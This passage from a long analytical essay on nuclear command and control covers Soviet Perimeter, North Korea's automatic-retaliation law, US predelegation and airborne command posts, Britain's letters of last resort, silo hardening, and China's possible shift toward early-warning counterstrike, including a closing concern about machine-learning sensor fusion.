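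His reading is more careful. Procurement papers can show that someone poured concrete and laid cable, but they are unlikely to reveal who has the authority to order a launch. They also don't support the idea that Perimeter had been out of use. Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians were spending lavishly to modernise it and keep it on alert.

In the same month, Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reports that one of Perimeter's developers says the modernised system can do without the final human decision once someone has activated it in the relevant mode. This would matter a great deal if true, but it is a second-hand report from a partisan source. Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Russian government who writes a newsletter, and Podvig, who knows the same investigation well, saw no such change. Even if accurate, the claim describes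 what the equipment can do after a human activates it. Korobushin described the same capability in 1992, and the documents suggest that the leadership of his day had declined it. The claim does not show that Russia has chosen to use this mode, though nothing public proves that it would not do so in a crisis.

### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union kept its arrangements for retaliation secret, but North Korea has put its own into a published law. The law, passed by parliament on 8 September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un, as president of state affairs, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. If an enemy attack endangers the system through which he commands them, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" (in the official English version), following a plan decided in advance. The targets are to include the enemy's command and the place from which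 the attack came.

A 2013 law had allowed the use of nuclear weapons only on a final order from the supreme commander and made no provision for his death. The change fits the expectation, mentioned in the second section, that the least secure nuclear states would feel the most pressure to automate. North Korea's arsenal is small, and South Korea has said publicly that it would strike the North's leadership in response to a nuclear attack.

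The law doesn't mention sensors, computers or any other device, although the word "automatically" suggests a machine. Nor does it specify who or what would launch the strike. The same article sets up a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to its execution. Such people could carry out a plan decided in advance, and in ordinary speech an official who acts without asking for permission acts automatically. The condition for the strike also suggests human involvement, because instruments can register a nuclear explosion or a dead telephone line, but someone has to judge whether a command system is in danger. The clause is most naturally read as a standing order to officers, which would make it predelegation. North Korea could have built a machine as well, but the text is not evidence that it has.

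In September 2023 North Korea also wrote its nuclear build-up into its constitution, which gave the policy a higher legal standing but did not explain how the automatic strike would work. The vagueness may be deliberate, because an enemy planning to kill Kim has to consider every possibility, including a machine, sealed instructions, and a general with orders to fire. North Korea gets the deterrent effect that Belyakov wanted from his notification without having to build anything.

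If officers would follow the North Korean clause, it is in one respect more dangerous than Perimeter as the witnesses described it. The Soviet reserve post had to confirm both nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the loss of the leadership before an order could go out. The North Korean clause requires neither, so a conventional air raid on a command bunker could satisfy it while Kim was still alive and able to decide for himself.

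## Keeping someone alive to give the order

More than sixty years before North Korea published its law, the United States secretly gave a few senior officers standing orders for retaliation if they could not reach the president. An enemy who hoped to prevent retaliation by killing the president then had to kill those officers too, or cut them off from the weapons. The United States and Britain both met the threat of decapitation by increasing the number of people who could order a launch and paying for communications that would survive an attack.

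### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

Eisenhower began in late 1956 by authorising air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

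*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the attacks that would have allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons: missiles fired at the United States from a submarine, an air or missile attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such forces occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. Eisenhower wanted to rule out a nuclear response to minor clashes.

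The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the order to Strategic Air Command, with many deletions. The order applied only when there was clearly no time for the president or his successor to decide, and it lapsed as soon as the commander could reach either of them. Before retaliating for an attack on the United States, he had to establish, by procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack had occurred. He could then strike only the enemy responsible. The version in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also told the commander to warn the crews of retaliating aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

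These conditions ruled out retaliating on warning alone. Predelegation could allow a launch order to be sent after Washington was lost, but it could not protect missiles in their silos from the first warheads.

Eisenhower went through the drafts himself. In June 1958 he said that leaving the matter to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might require more delegation. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The National Security Archive reports that in December Eisenhower did not want these commanders to pass their authority down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without a president's specific approval. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that if the instructions leaked, the allies might restrict the use of American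 nuclear weapons or try to expel American forces.

An attack on American forces abroad did not have to be nuclear. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun the Americans in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear ones. Burr points out that NATO planned to use them early anyway. He thinks Eisenhower tolerated the risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to make decisions that would destroy their own country.

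### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left Eisenhower's predelegation instructions in force through the crises over Berlin and Cuba. Robert McNamara concluded in January 1963 that predelegation was not in the American interest. He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and thought that only the president should decide. Yet in March 1964, for reasons that are unclear, he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, which Johnson understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's.

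That September Bundy summarised the rules for Johnson in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*:

| Situation | Contact with the president | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space, for defence only | Not required if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
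| Imminent missile attack from the sea, for defence only | Not required if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, for retaliation | Every effort required | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort required, as far as the commander could make it without losing his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

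Bundy traced the looser rule for defence to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon was much less serious if it would hit only military forces. Commanders therefore had the most freedom where time was shortest and few civilians were at risk.

By 1968 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. On 14 October Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, told Johnson that they required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack came and the president was dead or missing, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting*. Clifford proposed that the response should target one country or the other and could be limited, since the attack might be small or accidental. Under his proposal, commanders would also answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement,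 "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, calls the old response nearly automatic. An officer would have given the order, but under instructions that already fixed how much to fire and at whom. The danger Rostow saw came from that rigidity, and a machine following the same instructions would have posed the same danger.

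Under the 1968 papers, a commander's "personal authority" also passed to someone else if he was unavailable, so more people might order a launch. Bruce Blair's research indicates that predelegation continued at least until the late 1980s. Burr says it is not publicly known whether predelegation still exists, or whether plans to keep the president's legal successors alive have replaced it.

Succession could cause confusion too. According to notes from a March 1964 meeting, power would pass from the president to the vice president and then to McNamara. But the vice presidency was vacant, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. After an attack on Washington, McNamara and the Speaker might each have had reason to think he was in charge.

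### A general in the air

Authority to retaliate is of little use to a commander whose headquarters will be destroyed by the first missiles. On 3 February 1961, Strategic Air Command began keeping an EC-135, a converted jet transport, in the air over the central United States at all times. Its call sign was Looking Glass because it mirrored the underground command post in Nebraska. *The Airborne Command Post System* (Boensch, 2024) dates the last of the continuous flights to 24 July 1990. The crews logged more than 281,000 hours without an accident.

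An Air Force general was always aboard, with a battle staff of about twenty. Accounts differ on what he could do by himself. The Federation of American Scientists says the aircraft ensured that forces would act only as the president had dictated. The encyclopaedia article *Operation Looking Glass* says the general took over the president's authority "by law" once the ground command posts were gone. The declassified instructions suggest something in between. The president, not a statute, had given the head of Strategic Air Command conditional authority, and from 1968 it could pass to others, with the general in the air an obvious candidate.

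In 1967 these aircraft also became able to launch missiles themselves. Soviet warheads had become accurate enough to threaten the buried control centres where the Minuteman crews worked. On 17 April an aircraft launched a Minuteman by radio from a test range in California, and the aircraft on alert could later launch any or all of the 1,000 missiles. In peacetime the airborne crews had access to the armed missiles only for tests. Otherwise, they gained access only if an attack destroyed the ground crews or the ground crews handed over control. As with Perimeter, missiles could therefore leave their silos after their ground crews had died, but someone in the aircraft had to send the signal.

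Four more aircraft stood ready on the ground in South and North Dakota to do this work. In an emergency they could take off before the nuclear bombers, which shows how much the Air Force valued the ability to give an order compared with the weapons themselves. The four aircraft came off alert in September 1991.

After 1990 Looking Glass stayed mostly on the ground and flew at irregular intervals. An aircraft on the ground needs enough warning to get away, and the 1981 Pentagon study had found that a submarine attack could begin hitting the command system within three and a half minutes. Ending the constant flights therefore gave up some protection against the kind of attack they were meant to survive.

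The Navy took over the mission on 1 October 1998 with its E-6B, a converted airliner that also carries the launch equipment and a battle staff under a general or admiral. The Air Force is now taking it back, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Air Force Moving to Take Navy's 'Looking Glass' Mission* (2026). It could buy a new aircraft or add the job to the president's next airborne command post. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* reports a budget request of $65 million for 2027 and a forecast of $409.5 million for 2028.

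### Aircraft for the president and the submarines

The president has a flying command post of his own, and one took off without Carter during the false alarm of November 1979. *Why The E-4B Nightwatch Always Shadows Air Force One* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the present fleet of four E-4Bs, which are Boeing 747s that can stay up for days and withstand the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Three entered service in the 1970s in an earlier version. At least one is always on alert, and one follows the president abroad. When Donald Trump visited China in November 2026, an E-4B waited on Okinawa.

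The president or other senior officials could direct nuclear strikes from an E-4B, but going aboard does not give anyone launch authority. The aircraft keeps whoever has that authority alive and in contact with the forces. It cannot launch Minuteman missiles itself, according to TWZ's *New E-4C Doomsday Plane Could Take On Airborne ICBM Launcher Role*. The Air Force plans to replace its four E-4Bs with six to eight E-4Cs, which a contractor is converting from used Korean Air 747s. It expects to spend more than $10 billion over five years developing them.

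Submerged submarines are harder to reach because few radio frequencies penetrate seawater. FAS reports that the Navy began using transport aircraft with very-low-frequency transmitters to send them orders in the same year that Looking Glass began. Their successor, the E-6, entered service in 1989 and trails an antenna five miles long. The E-4B has a 15,000-foot wire for the same purpose (Cenciotti, 2026, *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines*). Crews on this mission relay orders but do not originate them.

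The Navy plans to replace its 16 E-6Bs with 31 E-130Js. TWZ's *Navy 'Doomsday Plane' Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js* puts the cost at $732.8 million each including development, or about $22.7 billion for the fleet. The Navy accepted the first airframe on 15 October 2026 (Seapower Magazine, *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet*, 2026). In November it added $1.13 billion to a contract for three test aircraft (Singsit, *Northrop Grumman wins $1.1bn US Navy contract for E-130J test aircraft*, 2026). Operational testing will not start before June 2033. The E-130J will not be able to launch Minuteman missiles, so the Air Force has to find another way to launch them before the last E-6B retires.

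Larsen (2019) explains in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that the services built links on many frequencies because some are easy to jam and others fail in the disturbed atmosphere after a nuclear explosion. He counts as many as 160 systems and calls them a "spaghetti bowl" that no rational analyst would have created. The network is hard to manage, but an enemy would also find it hard to be sure of having cut every link.

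### American command rockets

The United States had its own command rockets more than twenty years before Perimeter went on duty. Strategic Air Command asked for them in September 1961 and, according to FAS's *Emergency Rocket Communications System (ERCS)*, declared three small rockets in Nebraska operational on 11 July 1963. They stood above ground, where an attack could easily destroy them. In October 1967 the Air Force began moving the system to Minuteman missiles in hardened silos in Missouri.

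Each missile had two radio transmitters in place of a warhead. It would climb very high and broadcast a recorded attack order for up to thirty minutes to bombers in flight and forces on the ground. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Emergency Rocket Communications System*, there were six missiles at first and up to twelve by the mid-1980s. Launch crews on the ground or crews in airborne command posts could fire them. In a 1974 test, Pacific Command received the message clearly for 22 minutes.

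The rocket carried no crew, but TWZ's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes* notes that a person still had to decide to use it. TWZ speculates that missiles in silos whose crews had died might then have launched automatically. The Air Force retired the rockets in 1991. The museum attributes this to secure communications satellites, while TWZ attributes it to George H. W. Bush's decision to end the standing alert.

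The United States had these rockets for almost three decades without, as far as anyone has shown, adding an automatic trigger to them.

### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain is small enough for one attack to destroy its whole government. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the defence ministry, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that only the prime minister can authorise a launch, but in a crisis may name deputies to take over that decision if the prime minister dies. Gower explains that, in case the deputies die too, each new prime minister soon writes a letter to the commander of each missile submarine. Nobody but the prime minister knows what it says, and the commander opens it only if he concludes that Britain has suffered a devastating strike.

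He must first complete a long series of checks. One of the last, according to the historian Peter Hennessy as cited in Arms Control Wonk (2007), is to establish over several days that Radio 4's *Today* programme has gone off the air. Gower does not confirm this. The submarine has everything it needs to fire, with no coded locks, because after such a strike there might be no one left to send a code.

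In the letters, the prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, or to use his own judgement. The UK Defence Journal takes these options from a 2008 BBC documentary. Press reports add two more: placing the submarine under American command, or sailing to Australia. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, the defence ministry told a journalist that it had no documents on the options, according to Pashby in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so the letters provide no evidence of how many leaders would have retaliated.

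*The bomber will always get through* (2024), a post on the British defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, argues that the letters of last resort matter less than people assume. They come last in the sequence, after the prime minister and every deputy, but they are the clearest case of a leader deciding before any attack whether to launch nuclear weapons.

A letter that says "use your own judgement" is predelegation, but one that says "retaliate" is harder to classify, because the prime minister has already made the central choice, perhaps years earlier, without knowing who attacked or whether firing would still achieve anything. The president in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal would also have chosen his responses in advance, but a machine would have done the rest. In Britain a commander has to convince himself that his country has been destroyed, and then he and his crew, any of whom could refuse,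 have to carry out the order.

The letter is best described as a conditional order, in which the prime minister decides what should happen and the commander decides whether the condition is met. It differs from the precommitment of a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A prime minister can write "do not retaliate" without losing deterrence because, as Gower argues, an enemy can never rule out that the letter orders a strike.

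### Compared with an automatic trigger

| Arrangement | Who judges that the time has come | How an enemy could defeat it | Likely speed | How a wrongful launch could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander with predelegated authority | The commander | Kill him too, or cut his links to the forces | Minutes, including attempts to reach the president | He mistakes an accident for an attack, or exceeds his instructions |
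| Command aircraft | Whoever aboard has authority | Destroy it before take-off, or outlast its fuel | Minutes | As above |
| Letter of last resort | The submarine commander | Find and sink the submarine | Days | He wrongly concludes that Britain is gone |
| Automatic trigger | Its designers, beforehand | Destroy or deceive the sensors | Seconds once its conditions are met | An accident, a fault or false data meets the conditions |

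A fleet of aircraft costs $22.7 billion, but an automatic trigger would save only the cost of the general and his staff. Its order would still have to reach the submarines and silos after an attack, which takes most of the same aircraft, radios or rockets. Predelegation and sealed letters cost next to nothing.

An automatic trigger is faster than a general, but speed helps little against a decapitation strike. A designer who wants to avoid an accidental war will make the trigger wait for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, as Perimeter did. By then the first warheads have landed, and the surviving weapons can usually wait a few more minutes for a general to give the order.

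Unauthorised use is the main weakness of relying on people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person with launch authority has an even chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others, and a one in ten thousand chance of wrongly ordering a launch during a crisis.

| People with authority | Chance that none survives | Chance of a wrongful order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% |
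| 3 | 12.5% | 0.03% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 14 | 0.006% | 0.14% |

Each extra person who can give the order adds about the same risk but less protection than the one before. This favours a short list, such as Eisenhower's six or seven. Aircraft matter because commanders who all sit at known headquarters are likely to die together, and the first column of percentages would then be far too low.

### Taking the decision from elected leaders

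Predelegation, like automation, takes the launch decision away from the people voters chose to make it. In 1964 it also involved deceiving the voters. After Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, raised the subject, Johnson declared in Seattle on 16 September that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him to acknowledge that instructions existed for special contingencies, because his statement was open "to the charge of deception", but Johnson never corrected it.

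The objection is sound, but it gives no reason to prefer a machine. An elected leader who sets up an automatic trigger also decides beforehand and is absent when it fires. Predelegation at least leaves the decision with a person who can doubt the evidence. If the accidental explosion that McNamara feared occurred, a commander might well mistake it for an attack, but he might also wait to see whether another followed, or reach the president after all.

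It is less certain that a commander would use this freedom. The officers who rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had working satellites and telephones, and Washington was intact. A general in the air after a real explosion would have worse information and more reason to assume a major attack. His instructions might also leave him little to decide. The orders that Johnson decided to replace in October 1968 would have required him to strike China even if he doubted that it was involved in the attack.

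## Forces that can wait: submarines, hardened silos and China's low alert

Spare commanders, flying command posts and sealed letters allow a country to give its launch order late, but a late order is only useful if weapons survive to carry it out. The more weapons a country expects to survive an attack, the less it gains by firing before the attack lands, and the less reason it has to hand the decision to something faster than a person.

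### What speed is worth

A simple subtraction measures the gain:

value of speed = warheads usable if fired at once − warheads usable after riding out the attack

Suppose an imaginary country has 400 missiles in silos, each carrying one warhead, and an enemy whose first strike would destroy 90 percent of them. Its leaders could use all 400 warheads if they fired as soon as they heard the alarm but only 40 if they waited, a difference of 360 warheads.

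If the country also has 400 warheads on submarines at sea that the enemy can't find, it can fire 800 warheads at once or 440 after the attack. Waiting still loses 360 warheads, because the submarine warheads are usable either way, but the loss matters less. If 100 warheads are enough to deter the enemy, a country that has only silos and waits is left with 40, which is 60 too few, so its leaders have a strong reason to hurry. With submarines as well, it keeps more than four times what it needs, and the 360 warheads it could save by hurrying are surplus.

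| Force | Usable at once | Usable after the attack | Value of speed | Shortfall if 100 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 in silos, a tenth survive | 400 | 40 | 360 | 60 |
| 400 in harder silos, half survive | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 in silos (a tenth survive), 400 at sea | 800 | 440 | 360 | 0 |
| 200 in silos (a tenth survive), 200 at sea | 400 | 220 | 180 | 0 |
| 400 at sea | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

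The subtraction assumes that a launch order can still reach the weapons after the attack. If there is a 50 percent chance that the attack destroys every means of sending the order, the country with 440 surviving warheads can use only 220 on average, and the value of speed rises from 360 to 580. Submarines therefore reduce the pressure to hurry only if the command system also survives. The subtraction also leaves out the risk of starting a war over a false alarm.

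The number of warheads a country needs depends on their purpose. Destroying cities takes relatively few, and the attack can wait. A government that hopes to limit the damage to itself by destroying the enemy's remaining missiles needs many more, and must use them quickly because those missiles may be launched. Leitenberg (2026) accordingly classes missiles in silos as "time urgent" targets. According to Podvig's *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2021), limiting damage has always been the main mission of the American force. That would help explain why the United States kept an option to launch on warning despite its submarines, although the officials who defended the option in the 1970s mostly wanted to keep Soviet planners uncertain.

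Hardening a silo raises the number of missiles that survive, and a standard approximation shows by how much. Let *c* be the radius of the circle around the target in which half of the attacker's warheads would land, and *r* the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. The silo's chance of surviving one warhead is then

0.5^((r/c)²)

If half of an attacker's warheads would land close enough to destroy a silo, the silo has a 50 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 25 percent chance of surviving two. If engineers strengthen the silo so that a warhead must land twice as close to destroy it, the chances rise to 84 and 71 percent. In one of Leitenberg's examples, hardening a silo to 2,000 pounds per square inch probably keeps an attacking missile from being able to destroy it. The attacker can undo this with a more accurate missile, so hardening may not be a lasting solution.

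### The "small civil war" in Moscow

At the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about 1,000 light missiles and 200 heavy ones, nearly all of them in silos that could withstand no more than 30 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. A surprise attack would have destroyed most of them, and the Soviet Union apparently planned to strike first. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the choice of the next generation of missiles then set off a dispute so fierce that people called it the "small civil war".

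Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, wanted to keep the cheap missiles. He argued that they would deter an attack if there were enough of them and the country could fire first, and that any change would be complicated and expensive. The minister in charge of the missile industry agreed, as did Vladimir Chelomey, who had designed the light missile. Yuri Mozzhorin, the head of a leading rocket research institute, and Leonid Smirnov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission, opposed him. They thought it unreasonable to rely on weapons that had to be fired first, and wanted hardened silos and a strategy of retaliation. Dmitry Ustinov, the Central Committee secretary for the defence industry, supported them.

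The leadership gave the question to a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician who headed the Academy of Sciences. After more than a year it recommended riding out an attack and retaliating with what survived. The Defence Council confirmed this in July 1969. The military accepted the decision reluctantly, and Chelomey changed sides.

Several programmes followed from that choice. Builders began to harden the silos, and designers started work on a mobile long-range missile the same month. Putting several warheads on each missile also made sense for a country that expected only a few missiles to survive, because each survivor could deliver more warheads. American analysts saw these warheads as preparation for a first strike. A new command system had to get orders to the surviving missiles. Podvig reports that its designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as likely as a catastrophic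 collision with a large asteroid.

The Soviet silo force is a test of the idea that a country can tolerate heavy losses if enough survives. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used the papers of Vitaly Kataev, the Central Committee adviser, to count silos by strength. Of the 1,398 silos in 1979, only 334 could withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch, and 580 could withstand no more than 150. He calculates that about 300 missiles would have been left after an American first strike. Soviet procedure was to wait, even though launching before the strike landed could have kept as many as 1,100 missiles, almost four fifths of the force, from being destroyed in their silos.

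That makes sense given how little the planners thought they needed. More than 200 of the 300 surviving missiles had at least four warheads each, for a total of over 800. In the planning document on mobile launchers mentioned earlier, the planners expected only 15 percent of the launchers to survive. Firing before the attack would have saved more than six times as many, but they counted the 80 targets within reach of the surviving launchers as retaliation. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them", because their planners already expected to lose most of them.

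Gennady Khromov, the official whose notes Podvig published on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, gave two practical reasons for preferring to ride out an attack. It required less of the missiles and the command system than launching during the attack, and it gave the leaders more time to decide.

This history comes largely from people who took part in it. One of the main accounts is by Mozzhorin, who was on the winning side and had good reason to present the result as a victory for good sense. Bureaucratic interests also shaped the outcome, as the Soviet Union built three types of multiple-warhead missile instead of one largely to satisfy competing design bureaus. Podvig's accounts differ on whether anyone discussed launch on warning. In 2021 he wrote that nobody considered it because the Soviet Union had no early-warning system in 1969, but in his 2025 paper he wrote that planners had considered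 and rejected it. The silo figures are firmer evidence. They show that the Soviet Union did harden its silos but never finished the job, since two in five could still withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch in 1985.

Soviet policy in the early 1980s also fits the formula. American missiles had become more accurate, so fewer Soviet missiles were likely to survive an attack, and the Soviet Union responded by adding the option to launch during one. This allowed it to launch sooner, but it still required nuclear explosions before the order could be given.

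### Britain and France

The Soviet Union relied on land-based missiles partly because they were cheap and partly because its geography made it hard to deploy submarines, according to interviews with former Soviet officials that Burr and Savranskaya published. Britain and France have easy access to the Atlantic and too little territory to scatter silos across. Britain gave up its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998 and now depends entirely on four submarines, one of which is always at sea. France, which closed its land-based missile field in 1996, also has four missile submarines, with at least one on patrol, and keeps some nuclear missiles for aircraft.

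A British prime minister gains almost nothing by deciding quickly. The submarine on patrol can fire its missiles a week after an attack as well as in the first minute, and the letters of last resort make sense only for a weapon that can wait. Since the late 1990s Britain has said that its patrolling submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire. Firing at once might save some French aircraft or a submarine in port, but neither Britain nor France needs them to be able to retaliate. The arrangement's weakness is that it relies heavily on one submarine, which may be part of the reason for building more weapons. President Emmanuel Macron announced in 2026 that France would expand its arsenal, according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*.

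### How China managed without speed

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and immediately promised never to use such weapons first. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, presents the promise as self-restraint by a country that had faced nuclear coercion from the United States. For decades China also kept its force small and stored the warheads apart from the missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this strategy "assured retaliation", which means surviving a first strike and then answering it.

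Because China stored its warheads separately from its missiles, it could fire almost none of them at the first alarm, and a quick decision in Beijing would have achieved very little. But Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, points out that separate storage also slowed China down and made its weapons less likely to survive. He argues that accepting these disadvantages made it more believable that China meant its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

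China accepted the delay of mounting warheads before launch because it did not expect an attack without warning. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' yearly estimate, a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension or conventional war, which would give China time to prepare its missiles. China has also hidden launchers in tunnels across large mountain areas, so even a large nuclear power could not be sure of destroying them all.

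Analysts describe six stages of alert. The first is everyday readiness, and the next three raise the bases' readiness until their commanders may launch if a formal order comes. In the fifth, a preparatory order sends mobile units to their launch sites and gives the timing. The last is the launch order, which comes from the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. Like the Soviet preliminary command, the earlier stages let leaders respond to danger without firing anything.

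### Silo fields and "early warning counterstrike"

In 2020 China began building three fields of silos in its northern deserts, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three quarters of the American land-based force. Kristensen and colleagues estimate the Chinese stockpile at roughly 620 warheads in 2026, compared with a US government estimate in the low 200s for 2020.

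The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) connects the silos with a posture that it calls early warning counterstrike. It describes this as similar to launch on warning and says that China probably made progress towards it in 2024. The report offers this evidence:

- China probably launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. These can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.
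- Large ground radars can probably confirm what the satellites detect.
- In December 2024 China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre.
- It has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos.

If the satellite figures are right, Chinese leaders would have about 26 minutes between the alert and the impact of an American missile with a half-hour flight. For a submarine-launched missile with a fifteen-minute flight, they would have about 11. In that time, China would have to confirm the attack by radar, decide whether to launch, and carry out the launch.

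The report projects that China's stockpile will exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, though growth slowed in 2024. American forecasts about China have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which was far too many. In 2020 the Pentagon forecast that the stockpile would double within a decade, which proved far too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, also faults the Pentagon's record on the growth of the Chinese arsenal.

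### Whether China has changed its mind

China denies any change of policy. A government report of April 2026, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, still describes a "moderate" level of alert in normal times, a higher one under nuclear threat, and a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". That wording implies, without quite stating, that China would wait for the attack to land. Chinese officials have called the Pentagon's claims exaggerated but have barely acknowledged the silo fields.

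The new posture could lead China to break its promise of no first use by accident. If China launched in response to a real attack, it could say that the enemy had started the war, but if the alarm was false, China would have used nuclear weapons first.

According to Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, the Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin thinks that China's arsenal still has a limited capacity to retaliate and that China is reacting to American moves that undermine stability. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, Li describes a school of Chinese scholars who define stability as weak incentives to launch nuclear attacks or race for arms. By that definition, silos that make a first strike harder improve stability, but missiles that must be launched within minutes do not. Cheng also reviews other explanations,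 including ambitions for great-power status and a wish to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. She judges that China is "likely" adopting early warning counterstrike, but that outsiders don't know how much checking it will require or whether it will delegate authority.

Some American specialists are more sceptical of the evidence. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that commercial satellite images had not confirmed 100 loaded silos, though the Pentagon might have other intelligence. By July he and his colleagues had checked images from several companies and still found no widespread loading. Yet they reach their total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos, so the total depends partly on the claim they could not confirm. In their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), they estimate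 that only about 34 warheads might be mounted on missiles, and they call this figure very uncertain.

The exercises can also be interpreted in more than one way. In a November 2021 drill, a missile battalion was told that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and the commander ordered an immediate launch instead of evacuating. This resembles launch on warning, but it is unclear from the account whether the unit had nuclear missiles. *CMPR 2024 thoughts* (2024), an analyst's blog post, interpreted another launch drill as practice for launch on warning, largely because the Pentagon had described it under that heading. Kristensen and colleagues think China may want to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis without planning to fire first or on warning.

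China appears to be acquiring the ability to launch on warning but has not shown whether it will rely on it. Harold Brown wanted the United States to have this capability without adopting it as doctrine. China's interest is not new. Zhao (2015), in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, found hints of an early-warning system in China's defence white paper of that year, which also reaffirmed no first use.

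### More silos, more reason to hurry

The value-of-speed formula shows the possible effect of the change. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has 188 warheads for its mobile long-range missiles. If all of them were mounted in a crisis and half would survive an attack, China could use 188 at once or 94 later. Now suppose it fills the 320 desert silos with single-warhead missiles, a tenth of which would survive.

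| Chinese land-based force (survival rates invented) | Usable at once | Usable after the attack | Value of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile missiles only | 188 | 94 | 94 |
| Mobile missiles and 320 filled silos | 508 | 126 | 382 |

The value of speed quadruples, although more warheads survive than before. An attacker who assigned two warheads to each silo would also need 640 warheads for the desert fields alone. China would therefore be harder to disarm but would also gain more by firing quickly. Which effect matters more depends on how many warheads its leaders want to land. If 94 are enough, they can let the silos absorb the attack, as Soviet planners were prepared to do. If they want several hundred, for example to get past missile defences, the satellites and quick-launch missiles become much more important.

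There are also signs that China values a fast response over careful checking. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, report that one Rocket Force research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. They infer from technical papers that China probably has no firm rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. Korda inferred from China's satellites and radars that it was building a system of checks like the American and Russian ones. Neither kind of evidence can settle what the procedure is.

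Their main worry is software that combines readings from many sensors into a single verdict. Chinese military researchers are trying to build it, often with machine learning, and some expect AI to separate real attacks from false ones. A combined verdict could be more accurate than any one sensor. But officers who receive only the verdict cannot tell whether the radar agreed with the satellite, and sensors give much less protection against a false alarm when their errors are not independent.

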